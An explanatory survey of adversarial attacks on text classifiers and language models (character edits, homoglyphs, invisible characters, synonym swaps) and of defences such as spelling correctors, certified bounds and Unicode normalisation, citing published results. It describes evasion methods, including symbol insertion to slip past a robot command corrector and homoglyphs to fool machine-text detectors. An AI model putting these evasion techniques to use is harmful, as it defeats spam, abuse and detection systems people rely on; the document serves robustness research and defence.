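# Input pre-processing and certified worst-case bounds as defences for text classifiers

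## Attacks on text classifiers and how worst-case robustness is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. Spam filters, tools that flag abusive posts and systems that sort film reviews into positive and negative are all text classifiers. Most current ones are neural networks, which can be accurate on ordinary text and still assign a different label when somebody changes one letter or replaces a word with a synonym. An *adversarial example* is a text that somebody has altered to cause such an error, although a human reader would still give it the original label.

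One strategy against these attacks is to put a *pre-processor*, a component that alters the text, in front of the classifier to try to remove the attacker's edits. Another is to calculate an upper bound on the classifier's loss, its measure of error, that holds whichever permitted edit the attacker picks. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) brought this second approach to neural text classifiers.

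Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a *word vector*. This is a list of numbers (300 in the vectors Jia and colleagues started from) chosen so that words with similar uses have similar lists. The network uses these vectors to compute a probability for each label. The *loss* measures how far the probabilities are from the true label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until the average loss is low.

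### Kinds of change

The smallest edits change a single character. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a network that sorted news items by topic. The network classified an item containing "a mood of optimism" as World news with 57% confidence, but changing "mood" to "mooP" made it choose Science and Technology with 95% confidence. The network read words letter by letter, and one changed letter could move a word's internal vector close to those of unrelated words. For example, the vector for "loral", altered from "local", was closest to those for "moral" and "coral". A classifier that reads whole words has a different weakness, because a misspelling is usually outside its vocabulary and is replaced with a generic "unknown" token.

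Readers cannot see some character edits. *Homoglyphs* are characters that look the same but have different codes in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) lists several for the letter e, including the Latin e (U+0065) and the Cyrillic one (U+0435). A word with the Cyrillic letter looks normal to a reader, but software processes it as a different string. *Data interference* (2025) notes that such swaps can disrupt hate-speech detection. Invisible characters between the letters of a word have a similar effect.

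Synonym substitution attacks replace whole words. In an example from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), a network rated a review containing "terrible acting, terrible plot" negative with 78% confidence. After the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and changed a few other words, the network rated the review positive. Sometimes changing one word is enough. Jia and colleagues report a review whose predicted sentiment flipped when "found" became "discovered".

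An attacker can also add text, which *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) distinguishes from local edits to existing words. The addition may be a whole irrelevant sentence, such as "My sister liked the popcorn" at the end of a bad review, or a single word. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes an earlier attack, CLARE, in which a language model fills in blanks, so that "a dull film" might become "a rather dull film". A paraphrase rewrites the whole sentence, turning "The plot never convinced me" into "At no point did I find the plot convincing". *Modeling the Attack* (2025) classes paraphrase as a sentence-level change, along with changing tense and splitting or merging sentences.

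All of these count as attacks only if the text's true label stays the same. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a review also changes the classifier's answer, but the new answer is correct. To check that the labels stayed the same, Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the volunteers' answers matched the original label.

Checking that edits preserve the correct answer can greatly lower an attack's measured success rate. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on six decision models, which choose among options that the user supplies with the request. The edits ranged from misspellings to rewritten sentences, and some altered sensor readings. On Jev, the model used to develop the edits, at least one edit caused an error on 69.7% of the inputs that the model had first answered correctly. That figure fell to 36.6% when an attack counted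 as successful only if two other language models, which were not shown the correct answer, both still gave it for the edited input. On the other five models, which received the same edits, the check reduced success rates from between 39% and 52% to between 12% and 23%. The checking models may also answer validly edited inputs incorrectly, so the lower figures could be somewhat too low. Even by those figures, models of late 2026 still change their answers under small edits.

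### How an attacker searches

*TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for such attacks, divides each one into four parts: a goal (usually any wrong label), a rule for generating altered texts, constraints that reject texts that have been changed too much, and a search method. The search depends on the attacker's access. *destroR* (2025), a study of Bangla classifiers, explains that in a *black-box* attack the attacker can only submit texts and see the outputs. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker also has access to the network's internals.

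*Greedy search* needs only black-box access, if the classifier returns probabilities. The attacker tries every permitted change at every position, keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the true label, and repeats the process on the altered text. A variant that needs fewer queries first deletes each word in turn to rank the words by importance, then tries changes in that order. *Beam search* keeps the best few texts in every round, so changes that do little individually can still succeed in combination.

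*Genetic* search keeps a population of altered texts, 60 in the experiments of Alzantot and colleagues. In each round the program picks pairs of texts, favouring those closest to the wrong label, and builds a child from each pair by taking each word at random from either parent. It then makes one more substitution in the child. The new word must be among the old word's eight nearest neighbours in a vector space built to put synonyms close together, and a language model must rate it as plausible in context. Against a 2018 sentiment network, this search succeeded on 97% of the reviews the network had classified correctly. Using the same substitution step greedily succeeded on 52%.

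*Gradient-guided* search uses white-box access to avoid most of the trial and error. A gradient gives the rate at which the loss $J$ grows as each input number grows. Ebrahimi and colleagues represent a character as a row of zeros with a single one at that character's place in the alphabet. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ then lowers one entry and raises another, and the loss changes by roughly

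$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every possible replacement. A beam search then combines the most promising replacements.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search methods while holding the permitted changes constant. The target was BERT, a 2018 language model, trained to classify Yelp reviews. With substitute words from HowNet, a lexical database, greedy search succeeded on 93.2% of the reviews and needed an average of 3,668 queries per review. A variant that ranks words by the effect of deleting them reached 91.9% with 364 queries. Particle swarm optimisation, a relative of genetic search, reached 96.6% but needed 62,346. When the substitutes came from neighbouring word vectors, under an additional similarity rule, the same three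 searches reached only 39.5%, 33.7% and 47.2%. The permitted changes affected the success rate much more than the search method did, so a robustness figure means little unless the permitted changes are stated.

### The perturbation set and the worst-case loss

The *perturbation set* is that list of permitted changes in exact form: all the altered versions of an input that the attacker may submit. Take a text $x$ with words $x_1,\dots,x_L$, and let $S(x,i)$ be the words that may stand at position $i$, including the original one. For word substitutions the perturbation set is

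$$B(x)=\{(\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_L):\ \tilde x_i\in S(x,i)\ \text{for every } i\}.$$

Jia and colleagues took their substitutes from the same synonym space as the genetic attack, again with at most eight per word and a language model to filter out implausible ones. In the original attack, the permitted words depended on the substitutions already made, so one swap could allow or forbid others, and a word could drift from synonym to synonym until it lost its original meaning. But Jia and colleagues fixed the set of permitted words, $S(x,i)$, relative to the unaltered text and allowed one substitution per position. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on certification, still defines its set word by word in this way. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) does the same for typos, allowing at most one per word. Huang and colleagues instead cap the number of edits in the whole text.

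Let $f$ be the classifier, $y$ the true label and $\ell$ the loss. The *worst-case loss*, which some papers call the robust loss, is the highest loss on any member of the set:

$$\max_{\tilde x\in B(x)}\ \ell\big(f(\tilde x),y\big).$$

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test examples that the classifier labels correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it labels correctly on every member of the perturbation set. For $n$ test examples,

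$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ \min_{\tilde x\in B(x_k)}\mathbf 1\,[f(\tilde x)=y_k],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The minimum is 1 only if no permitted version causes an error, so a single bad version among billions loses the whole text.

When the perturbation set is small, a computer can test every altered version of a text. Huang and colleagues give the example of a short sentence, "you 've seen them a million times", with up to three typos, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. It has 2,951 versions. With synonyms in longer texts, the number of versions grows quickly because the choices at different positions multiply. A text of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes for each has $(T+1)^W-1$ altered versions, so twenty words with four substitutes each give about 95 trillion. In Jia and colleagues' work on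 IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews that a classifier must sort into positive and negative, the median review had $10^{31}$ permitted versions, and the largest count was $10^{271}$. Testing every version of the median review at a million per second would take about $3\times10^{17}$ years.

Random sampling is a poor substitute for enumeration because it can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find it quickly.

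### An upper and a lower limit

Robust accuracy on such sets is therefore usually out of direct reach, and researchers enclose it between two numbers that they can compute.

*Attack accuracy* is the share of test examples that the classifier still labels correctly after a particular attack has altered them. It is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Every error the attack finds is real, but when it finds none for an example, the classifier may still mislabel some other altered version.

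*Certified accuracy* is the share of test examples for which somebody has proved that the classifier is correct on the whole perturbation set. The proof, or *certificate*, rests on a number at least as large as the worst-case loss, which one method obtains by passing intervals through the network. If even this overestimate is too small for an error, no permitted version can cause one. If it is larger, nothing follows, since the text may be safe and the calculation merely too coarse. Certified accuracy is for this reason a lower bound:

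$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{attack accuracy}.$$

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test texts correctly. An attack finds altered versions of 30 of these that the classifier mislabels, so accuracy under attack is 60%. A certification method proves that 45 of the remaining 60 texts withstand every allowed change. Robust accuracy is therefore between 45% and 60%, with 15 texts undecided. If a better search breaks 5 of the 15, the upper limit drops to 55%. If a tighter calculation then certifies 4 more, the lower limit rises to 49%, leaving 6 texts undecided.

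The gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy varies widely. Jia and colleagues evaluated convolutional networks, a fairly simple architecture, on 1,000 IMDB reviews. For a network trained using the bound, attack accuracy was 75.0% and certified accuracy was 74.2%, which leaves eight reviews undecided. For a network trained on randomly altered copies of the reviews, the figures were 35.2% and 0.3%, so its robust accuracy could be almost anywhere between them.

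Their upper limits came from genetic search, which has since turned out not to be the strongest method. In the HowNet comparison on Yelp, Yoo and colleagues found that it succeeded 89.3% of the time, against 93.2% for simple greedy search. A better attack might well lower the 35.2%, but it could not bring the other network below 74.2%, because the certificate covers every version in the set, including those that no search has tried. The guarantee does not cover changes outside the set, such as an inserted sentence when the set contains only synonym swaps, and it is of no use where a permitted "synonym" changes the true label.

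### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Carlini and colleagues ask defenders for a full *threat model*, which states the attacker's goal and knowledge as well as what the attacker may submit. The attacker's knowledge often determines whether a pre-processor works as a defence.

With a pre-processor $g$, the defended system outputs $f(g(x))$. A *fixed attack* is prepared against the bare classifier: the attacker searches for a version $\tilde x$ on which $f(\tilde x)$ is wrong, and the defender then measures how often $f(g(\tilde x))$ is right. An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and searches for a version on which $f(g(\tilde x))$ itself is wrong. In *AuxBlocks* (2019), a static adversary knows only the parameters of the original model, while an adaptive one also knows those of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also requires the attack to come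 after the defender has fully specified the defence, and gives the attacker another turn if the defender then modifies it.

Carlini and colleagues justify giving the attacker this much knowledge by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a mechanism should stay secure even when the opponent knows how it works, with only a small, replaceable secret such as a key kept hidden. They give very little weight to evaluations without an adaptive attacker. A good score against a fixed attack may mean only that $g$ disrupts edits tuned to $f$, while other edits from the same perturbation set still work.

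Even a sincere adaptive evaluation can miss attacks that work. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They circumvented all thirteen, mostly with simpler attacks than the original papers had used, although nearly all of those papers had included adaptive attacks. The result does not carry over directly to text, because these defences measured changes by numerical distances that suit images better. But attack accuracy for text classifiers is also only as informative as the search behind it, so if a pre-processor has no other evidence in its favour, its case depends on how hard somebody has tried to break the complete pipeline. A valid certificate for the complete system already accounts for the worst member of the perturbation set, so knowing the defence does not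 help an attacker who stays inside that set.

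## Correcting misspellings before classification

A spelling corrector is the most obvious pre-processor to put in front of a text classifier. If it turned every misspelling back into the intended word, the classifier would receive only ordinary text and would need no changes. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, built a corrector to withstand deliberate misspellings. They trained it separately from the classifier, so one corrector could serve several classifiers. It needed no labelled examples, because a program can produce training data by misspelling ordinary text.

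The attacker in the experiments could make four kinds of edit: swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add a letter, or replace a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. Edits could not change a word's first or last letter, and words of fewer than four letters and function words such as "the" were off limits. These rules follow psychological studies in which people could still read words whose middle letters were out of order. In a small check, readers assigned the original sentiment to 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled the classifier, and to 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

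### The word recogniser

The corrector extends the semi-character recurrent network, a 2017 design by Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues that represents each word with three blocks of numbers. The first block marks the first letter, the second marks the last letter, and the third counts the letters in between without recording their order. Each block has one number for each of 66 possible characters, so each word is represented by 198 numbers. "Beautiful" becomes an initial b, a final l, and a middle containing two u's and one each of a, e, f, i and t. The misspelling "beuatiful" has the same representation, since swapping inner letters has no effect. Dropping the o from "downbeat" changes only one count, by one.

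A recurrent network then processes the sentence in both directions, carrying information from one word to the next. Its output at each position can therefore depend on the words on either side. This context is needed to distinguish words such as "form" and "from", which have the same first letter, last letter and middle letters. At each position the network assigns a probability to every word in a vocabulary of 10,000, and the most probable word replaces the original. Pruthi and colleagues trained the network to restore film reviews in which they had misspelled the words at random.

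A fixed vocabulary leaves a gap, because the network can only output words that are in it. For rare words and names it often returns "unknown" instead, and an attacker can exploit those positions. The paper compares three fallbacks:

- *Pass-through* leaves the word as it was, including any misspelling.
- The *neutral* fallback replaces it with "a", a word that is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
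- The *background* fallback sends it to a second recogniser, which Pruthi and colleagues trained on 54,000 IMDB reviews with a vocabulary of 78,470 words.

The background fallback, which backs up a small specialised vocabulary with a large one, restored words best. When a program randomly misspelled every eligible word in the test reviews, this fallback got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.2% for pass-through and 10.6% for the neutral word. After the Deadline, the best free spell checker the team found, got 11.2% wrong. The large recogniser alone got 8.7% wrong. It had more words to confuse with one another, and their frequencies in its training text differed from those in the test reviews.

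### Accuracy under one and two edits

Pruthi and colleagues attacked the complete pipeline to measure how the classifier performs when an attacker chooses the typos, which word error rates under random typos do not show. The classifier was BERT, trained to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For one edit, they tried every permitted change to a review, so the result is the robust accuracy for that small perturbation set. For two edits, they kept the single edit that most reduced the classifier's confidence and then tried every change to the remaining words. Because this search is greedy, the two-edit figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

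| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | One edit (%) | Two edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Random misspellings added to training | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| After the Deadline spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, background model | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

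One well-chosen edit reduced BERT's accuracy to below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The recogniser with the neutral fallback restored most of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by two points.

*Adversarial training*, which adds successful attacks to the training data, hardly helped. Pruthi and colleagues repeatedly searched for misspelled reviews that fooled the current classifier and trained on them, until accuracy stopped improving. The classifier learned to handle those misspellings but failed when an attacker misspelled other words at test time. The recogniser has a more direct training signal because every misspelled word is paired with its correct form, whereas a sentiment label doesn't identify the misspelled word.

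Results also varied with the kind of edit. Swapping letters did not affect the version with the neutral fallback, whose accuracy stayed at 88.3% under one or two swaps, because the recogniser's input ignores the order of inner letters. With pass-through, one swap still lowered accuracy by about four points, since unknown words reached BERT in their altered spelling. Adding letters lowered the neutral version's accuracy the most, to 78.0% with one edit. The ordinary spell checker did best on keyboard slips, where its 80.0% accuracy with one edit was slightly higher than the neutral fallback's.

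### Sensitivity

The neutral fallback made over 50% more word errors than the background model, yet it protected BERT better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call *sensitivity*: the number of distinct outputs that an attacker can induce, divided by the number of misspellings tried. If ten misspellings of a word lead the recogniser to four different outputs, the sensitivity is 0.4. For a sentence $s$ with misspelled versions $s'_1,\dots,s'_n$, a recogniser $W$, and a function $V$ that converts text into the classifier's input,

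$$S=\mathbb E_s\left[\frac{\#\{V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))\}}{n}\right],$$

where $\#$ counts the distinct members and $\mathbb E_s$ averages over sentences. In practice they picked one word at random in each sentence and generated every permitted misspelling of it.

Suppose the first recogniser returns "unknown" for twenty misspellings of a rare adjective. The background model may restore the adjective in fourteen cases and produce five different wrong words in the other six. Its error rate is low, but the attacker can choose among five wrong words, one of which may reverse the sentiment. The neutral fallback always returns "a", so it gets all twenty wrong and loses whatever the adjective contributed. However, this gives the attacker only one outcome to try, which favours neither label. For BERT, sensitivity over all four kinds of edit was 11.3% with the neutral word, 14.7% with the background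 model and 30.3% with pass-through. The fallbacks with lower sensitivity were more robust.

The function $V$ matters because the same output can give an attacker many options against one classifier and few against another. BERT splits an unfamiliar string into pieces, so each new misspelling that passes through is a new input. A classifier that reads whole words replaces all such misspellings with the same "unknown" token. With this type of classifier, pass-through and the neutral word both had a sensitivity of 11.3%, while the background model had the highest, 13.1%. Pass-through and the neutral word also gave higher accuracy under one edit, 63.2% each, compared with 59.6% for the background model and 58.6% for the undefended classifier.

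With the ordinary spell checker, this classifier's accuracy was 55.8%, lower than with no defence. This is probably because the undefended classifier turns most misspellings into "unknown", while a spell checker can turn them into real words with different meanings. A corrector can therefore give an attacker ways to mislead the classifier that would not exist without it.

Sensitivity is still only a rough guide. It counts outputs but does not measure whether they do harm, so a recogniser that replaced every word with "a" would score very well but be useless. It is also informative only for comparing correctors against the same kind of edit, because the denominator, the number of possible edits, differs between kinds. A word of seven different letters has four possible swaps of neighbouring inner letters but 156 possible insertions of a lower-case letter. If the recogniser gives one output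 in each case, sensitivity is 25% for swaps and 0.6% for insertions. In the measurements, too, insertions had by far the lowest sensitivity (0.8% with the neutral word, against 17.5% for swaps), although they were the most damaging attack.

### A typo in every word

An attacker has no particular reason to stop at two edits. Jones and colleagues tested the same kind of corrector, with the neutral fallback and BERT as the classifier, against an attacker who could put one typo in every word. The first and last letters still had to stay in place, but the attacker could also alter short words and function words, and substituted letters no longer had to be neighbours on the keyboard. "The movie was miserable" could become "thae mvie wis misreable". A film review in their test data had on average about 5 million permitted versions when the attacker could alter two words, and about $10^{97}$ when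 the attacker could alter every word.

They trained a corrector for each of six tasks. One is to classify the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). The others are to judge whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing, whether one passage implies another (MNLI and RTE), and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

| Task | BERT, clean (%) | With corrector, clean (%) | BERT, attacked (%) | With corrector, attacked (%) |
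|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 89.6 | 8.7 | 53.2 |
| MRPC | 87.7 | 80.9 | 10.0 | 30.1 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 87.6 | 17.4 | 52.0 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 75.9 | 0.7 | 23.0 |
| QNLI | 88.6 | 80.5 | 0.7 | 32.3 |
| RTE | 71.1 | 54.9 | 1.8 | 21.3 |
| Average | 86.2 | 78.2 | 6.6 | 35.3 |

The pipeline was still much more accurate with the corrector than with no defence, but its accuracy fell by more than half. On four of the six tasks, it did worse than random guessing.

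These figures come from a weak beam search that altered one word at a time and kept only five versions. To save computation, it tried only four random typos for short words and only deletions for longer ones. It therefore examined a tiny fraction of the permitted versions, and Jones and colleagues think the true robust accuracy is probably far below 35.3%.

The drop occurs because an attacker chooses the typos. Their density alone does not explain it, since standard training already misspells words throughout a text. A corrector that gets one word in ten wrong leaves about two errors in a twenty-word review. When the typos are random, those errors fall anywhere, often on words that hardly affect the label, but an attacker can direct them at the words that matter and choose among the corrector's possible wrong outputs for each.

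The number of possible corrected texts grows exponentially with the number of words the attacker can edit. If the attacker can make the corrector output either the right word or one of two wrong words at each of twenty positions, editing any one word can produce 41 corrected texts, including the right one. Editing all twenty can produce $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion. Low sensitivity at each word slows this growth but does not prevent it. Because a wrong correction can be almost any word in the vocabulary and also depends on the neighbouring words, listing every text the classifier might receive is impractical. Jones and colleagues give this as the reason that robust accuracy cannot be calculated exactly for this kind of typo corrector. Their alternative maps many spellings to one form, which keeps the list short enough to enumerate.

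The protected first and last letters were just as important. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) tested the word recogniser and the encodings of Jones and colleagues against a new attack called Charmer. Both defences worked only when the attacker followed the rules used in their original tests, which barred changing a word's first or last letter and editing the same word twice. Without these rules, the attack succeeded every time. Lifting the restriction on either the first or the last letter sharply raised its success rate. The recogniser's design may explain this, because it gives the first and last letters separate blocks of numbers and its training examples never contained an error in either.

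Whether those rules are reasonable depends on the purpose of the text. They keep each word readable, but a reader can usually tell that a review is negative even if one word in it is unintelligible. The 2024 paper therefore argues that an attacker on a sentence classifier can make a word unintelligible and still get the message across. Spammers who write "vviagra" also don't have to follow rules from a psychology experiment. The paper concludes that such correctors give a false sense of robustness and considers adversarial training more promising, although adversarial training gained BERT only about one point against single edits in the 2019 experiments. The two findings are not strictly contradictory, because the results of adversarial training depend heavily on the attack that supplies its examples.

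### Errors that correction introduces

A corrector runs on every text, and most texts contain no attack. In the tests by Jones and colleagues, adding the corrector lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text by an average of eight points. The loss was smallest on film reviews and question pairs, at about four points. It was largest, at about 16 points, on RTE, a yes-or-no task of judging whether one passage implies another, where BERT ended up not much better than guessing. The answer in RTE often depends on a single name or detail, so one wrong replacement can change it.

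On 200 sentence pairs from MRPC, which come from news reports, Pruthi and colleagues found that the neutral fallback lowered clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% because it replaced correctly spelled names. Pass-through kept the full 89.0%. Under a two-edit attack, the neutral fallback was slightly more accurate, at 82.5% compared with 81.5% for pass-through. For text full of names, the neutral fallback was therefore the worse choice unless attacks were very common.

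Correction is much easier with a narrower vocabulary, as work on robots shows. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) attacked models that turn a camera image and a written command into a robot's movements. With a command such as "put the bowl on the staove", the robot could end up putting the bowl on a plate. An attack counted as successful only if the robot did the attacker's chosen task and failed the original one, which is harder than causing just any error.

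Their spelling corrector is simpler than the recurrent network. It has a list of common function words and the verbs, objects and places in the robot's tasks. For a word not on the list, it finds the listed word that can be reached with the fewest letter insertions, deletions and substitutions. It replaces the original word if there is exactly one nearest word and the distance is at most one or two edits, depending on the original word's length. "Staove" is one deletion from "stove", so it becomes "stove".

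On one set of simulated tasks, this corrector cut the attack's success rate from 95.1% to 31.8%, while the robot kept 96.9% of its success on clean commands. The attacker was adaptive and searched for attacks with the corrector in place. Puthumanaillam and colleagues explain that an attack can get past the corrector by inserting a symbol, as in "st@ove", which splits the word into pieces that the corrector may be unable to match.

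The same procedure can damage a correct command. Puthumanaillam and colleagues give the hypothetical example of "put the pan on the tray", where "pan" is missing from the list and "pen" is on it. The two words differ by one letter, so the corrector would change the command to "put the pen on the tray". A stricter corrector is not necessarily safer, because raising the permitted distance catches more typos but also changes more correct words.

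### Correction by language models

Large language models can draw on far more context than a small recurrent network, so they might correct misspellings better. *Robustness of Prompting* (2025) describes one such corrector that needs no special training. A model such as GPT-4o is instructed to repair the wording of a question while preserving its answer, and the repaired question is then used in the answering step.

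*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports discouraging results for this approach. The typos were random, not adversarial, and the tasks were reasoning problems, though one of them, BoolQ, is close to classification because the model reads a passage and answers yes or no. Typos still reduce the accuracy of recent models, so there was lost accuracy for a corrector to recover. With one word in ten misspelled by a keyboard slip, GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With extended reasoning switched on, the drop was larger, from 90.5% to 75.8%.

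Zhu and colleagues ran the input to Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, through several correctors. Keyboard slips had lowered its BoolQ accuracy from 83% to 73%. A spell checker recovered three points, but it lowered accuracy by one point when the typos were swapped letters. On school mathematics problems, it raised accuracy by about two points with keyboard slips and lowered it by about four with swapped letters. With only 100 questions per condition, differences this small could easily be chance, and they are not evidence of a dependable benefit.

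Asking the model to repair its own input had much larger effects, in both directions. On the mathematics problems, it recovered half of the accuracy lost to keyboard slips. On BoolQ, it reduced accuracy from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. Random guessing would score about 50%, so lost information cannot fully explain the 13%, and many of the rewritten prompts probably no longer led to a plain yes or no. Llama-3.3-70B, a repair model nearly nine times as large, avoided this collapse and recovered all of the loss on BoolQ with keyboard slips, but it did not improve accuracy in the other three conditions.

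Zhu and colleagues also built a more cautious corrector that looked for suspicious words and replaced them with close matches from a vocabulary. It found misspelled words fairly reliably, but its replacements were right only 67–70% of the time, with a false-repair rate of 22–25%. Across eight combinations of four models and two tasks, it significantly improved none and made one significantly worse. They attribute this to the wrong replacements. A model can sometimes recover the intended word from a misspelling, whereas a fluent wrong word changes the meaning and leaves no sign of the error.

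A corrector that has only the altered text cannot fix some typos. If swapped digits turn 35 into 53, the result is still a valid number, and nothing in its spelling reveals the change. An attacker who can turn one valid word or number into another therefore removes the evidence a corrector needs. In the mathematics problems, typos in numbers turned a correct answer into a wrong one 77% of the time, compared with 33% for other typos. When Zhu and colleagues restored the original tokens, accuracy returned to its clean level on all four models, so the models could still solve the problems when given the right input.

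## Mapping many spellings or synonyms to one form

A pre-processor can make a classifier robust by giving the same output for every version of a text that the attacker may submit. Unlike a spelling corrector, it does not have to recover the word that the writer intended. It could turn "movie", "moive" and "mvie" into the same arbitrary symbol, provided that it did so consistently and the classifier was trained on its output. A pre-processor that works this way is called an *encoder*, and its output is the text's *encoding*.

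Let $\alpha$ be the encoder and $g$ the classifier behind it, so that the system answers a text $x$ with $g(\alpha(x))$. If

$$\alpha(\tilde x)=\alpha(x)\quad\text{for every }\tilde x\in B(x),$$

then $g$ receives the same input whichever version the attacker picks, and its answer cannot change. The argument assumes nothing about $g$, so it applies to BERT as well as to a small network, and it covers adaptive attackers too. If the condition holds for every test example, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy.

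The drawback is that the classifier can no longer tell apart two texts with the same encoding. It is hard to merge all the versions that an attacker can reach from one text without also merging texts that have different labels.

### Characters that look the same

Mapping many spellings to one form is easiest when the attack leaves the visible text alone. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a paper on attacks against automated fact-checking, describes and reuses an attack by Boucher and colleagues that changes only how a computer stores the text. The attacker swaps letters for homoglyphs, inserts invisible characters, or adds control characters that reverse the order of letters on the screen or make the display delete a letter. The classifier then receives the "unknown" token or the wrong word pieces in place of the altered words. The attack needs only black-box access and uses an evolutionary search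 to look for a limited number of changes that most lower the correct label's score. In the fact-checking experiments, it often changed names and main verbs, the words on which a claim depends.

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) tested such edits on 566 synthetic texts using Laya, an open model that picks one of several listed options. Inserting an invisible zero-width space after every character turned 72% of a fine-tuned Laya's correct answers into wrong ones. Replacing every letter that has a Cyrillic look-alike did so for 57%, and adding a character that reverses the display direction did so for only 2.6%. Across 16 edits, this share closely followed the growth in the number of tokens, and the display-direction character was among the edits that left the tokens mostly intact.

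*Unicode normalisation* replaces the different ways of storing a character with one standard form. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, put such a normaliser in front of a classifier that detects machine-written text. It applies five rules in order:

1. Replace look-alikes with ordinary Latin letters, using a table of Cyrillic, Greek, full-width and stylised characters.
2. Replace curly quotation marks, long dashes and fraction signs with plain equivalents.
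3. Split each accented character into a letter and an accent, delete the accent, and recombine what remains.
4. Delete every character in Unicode's "format" category, which includes zero-width characters and direction marks.
5. Collapse runs of whitespace.

If an attacker writes "great" with a Cyrillic e and puts a zero-width space after the r, the first rule restores the Latin e and the fourth removes the space, so the classifier receives "great". Look-alikes need their own table because Unicode treats the Latin and Cyrillic e as different letters, so splitting off accents does not turn one into the other.

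### How much normalisation recovers

*GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on detecting machine-written text that compared detectors with and without this kind of cleaning. Nine teams submitted 23 entries, which were tested on the RAID dataset. Its machine-written texts came from eleven language models of 2023 or earlier, and the organisers altered them with eleven kinds of attack. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written texts, then measured the share of machine-written texts it caught.

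Homoglyphs were the hardest attack, although the teams had the code that produced them. Detection averaged 49.2% over all entries and baselines, compared with 60.6% for paraphrases and 61.3% for synonym swaps. One team, Pangram, normalised all incoming text. Its detector caught 99.3% of texts with zero-width spaces, the same as for unaltered texts, but only 91.9% of those with homoglyphs. The difference may arise because a normaliser can undo a homoglyph only if its table lists that character.

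Another team, CNLP-NITS-PP, first classified the attack and then cleaned the text to suit it. One of its detectors caught only 46.7% of unaltered machine-written texts, and the rate was the same after an attacker added zero-width spaces, extra whitespace or paragraph breaks, or swapped upper and lower case. The cleaning removed these attacks completely, but the detector still missed more than half of the texts. With homoglyphs, the rate fell to 20.8%. Dugan and colleagues also conclude that paraphrases, synonym swaps, deleted articles and misspellings are harder to clean up, because they add or destroy information.

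Mady and colleagues tested their own normaliser on RAID under a stricter threshold, which wrongly flagged only 1% of human-written texts. Normalisation restored the original text byte for byte after three of the attacks (homoglyphs, zero-width spaces and extra whitespace). It raised their detector's detection rate from 85.78% to 96.98% for homoglyphs and from 73.80% to 96.98% for zero-width spaces, matching the rate for unaltered text. They used the same trained network with and without normalisation, so the difference cannot come from chance variation between training runs. That variation can be large. In another configuration, the detection raates of three runs with different random seeds spanned 10.68 points.

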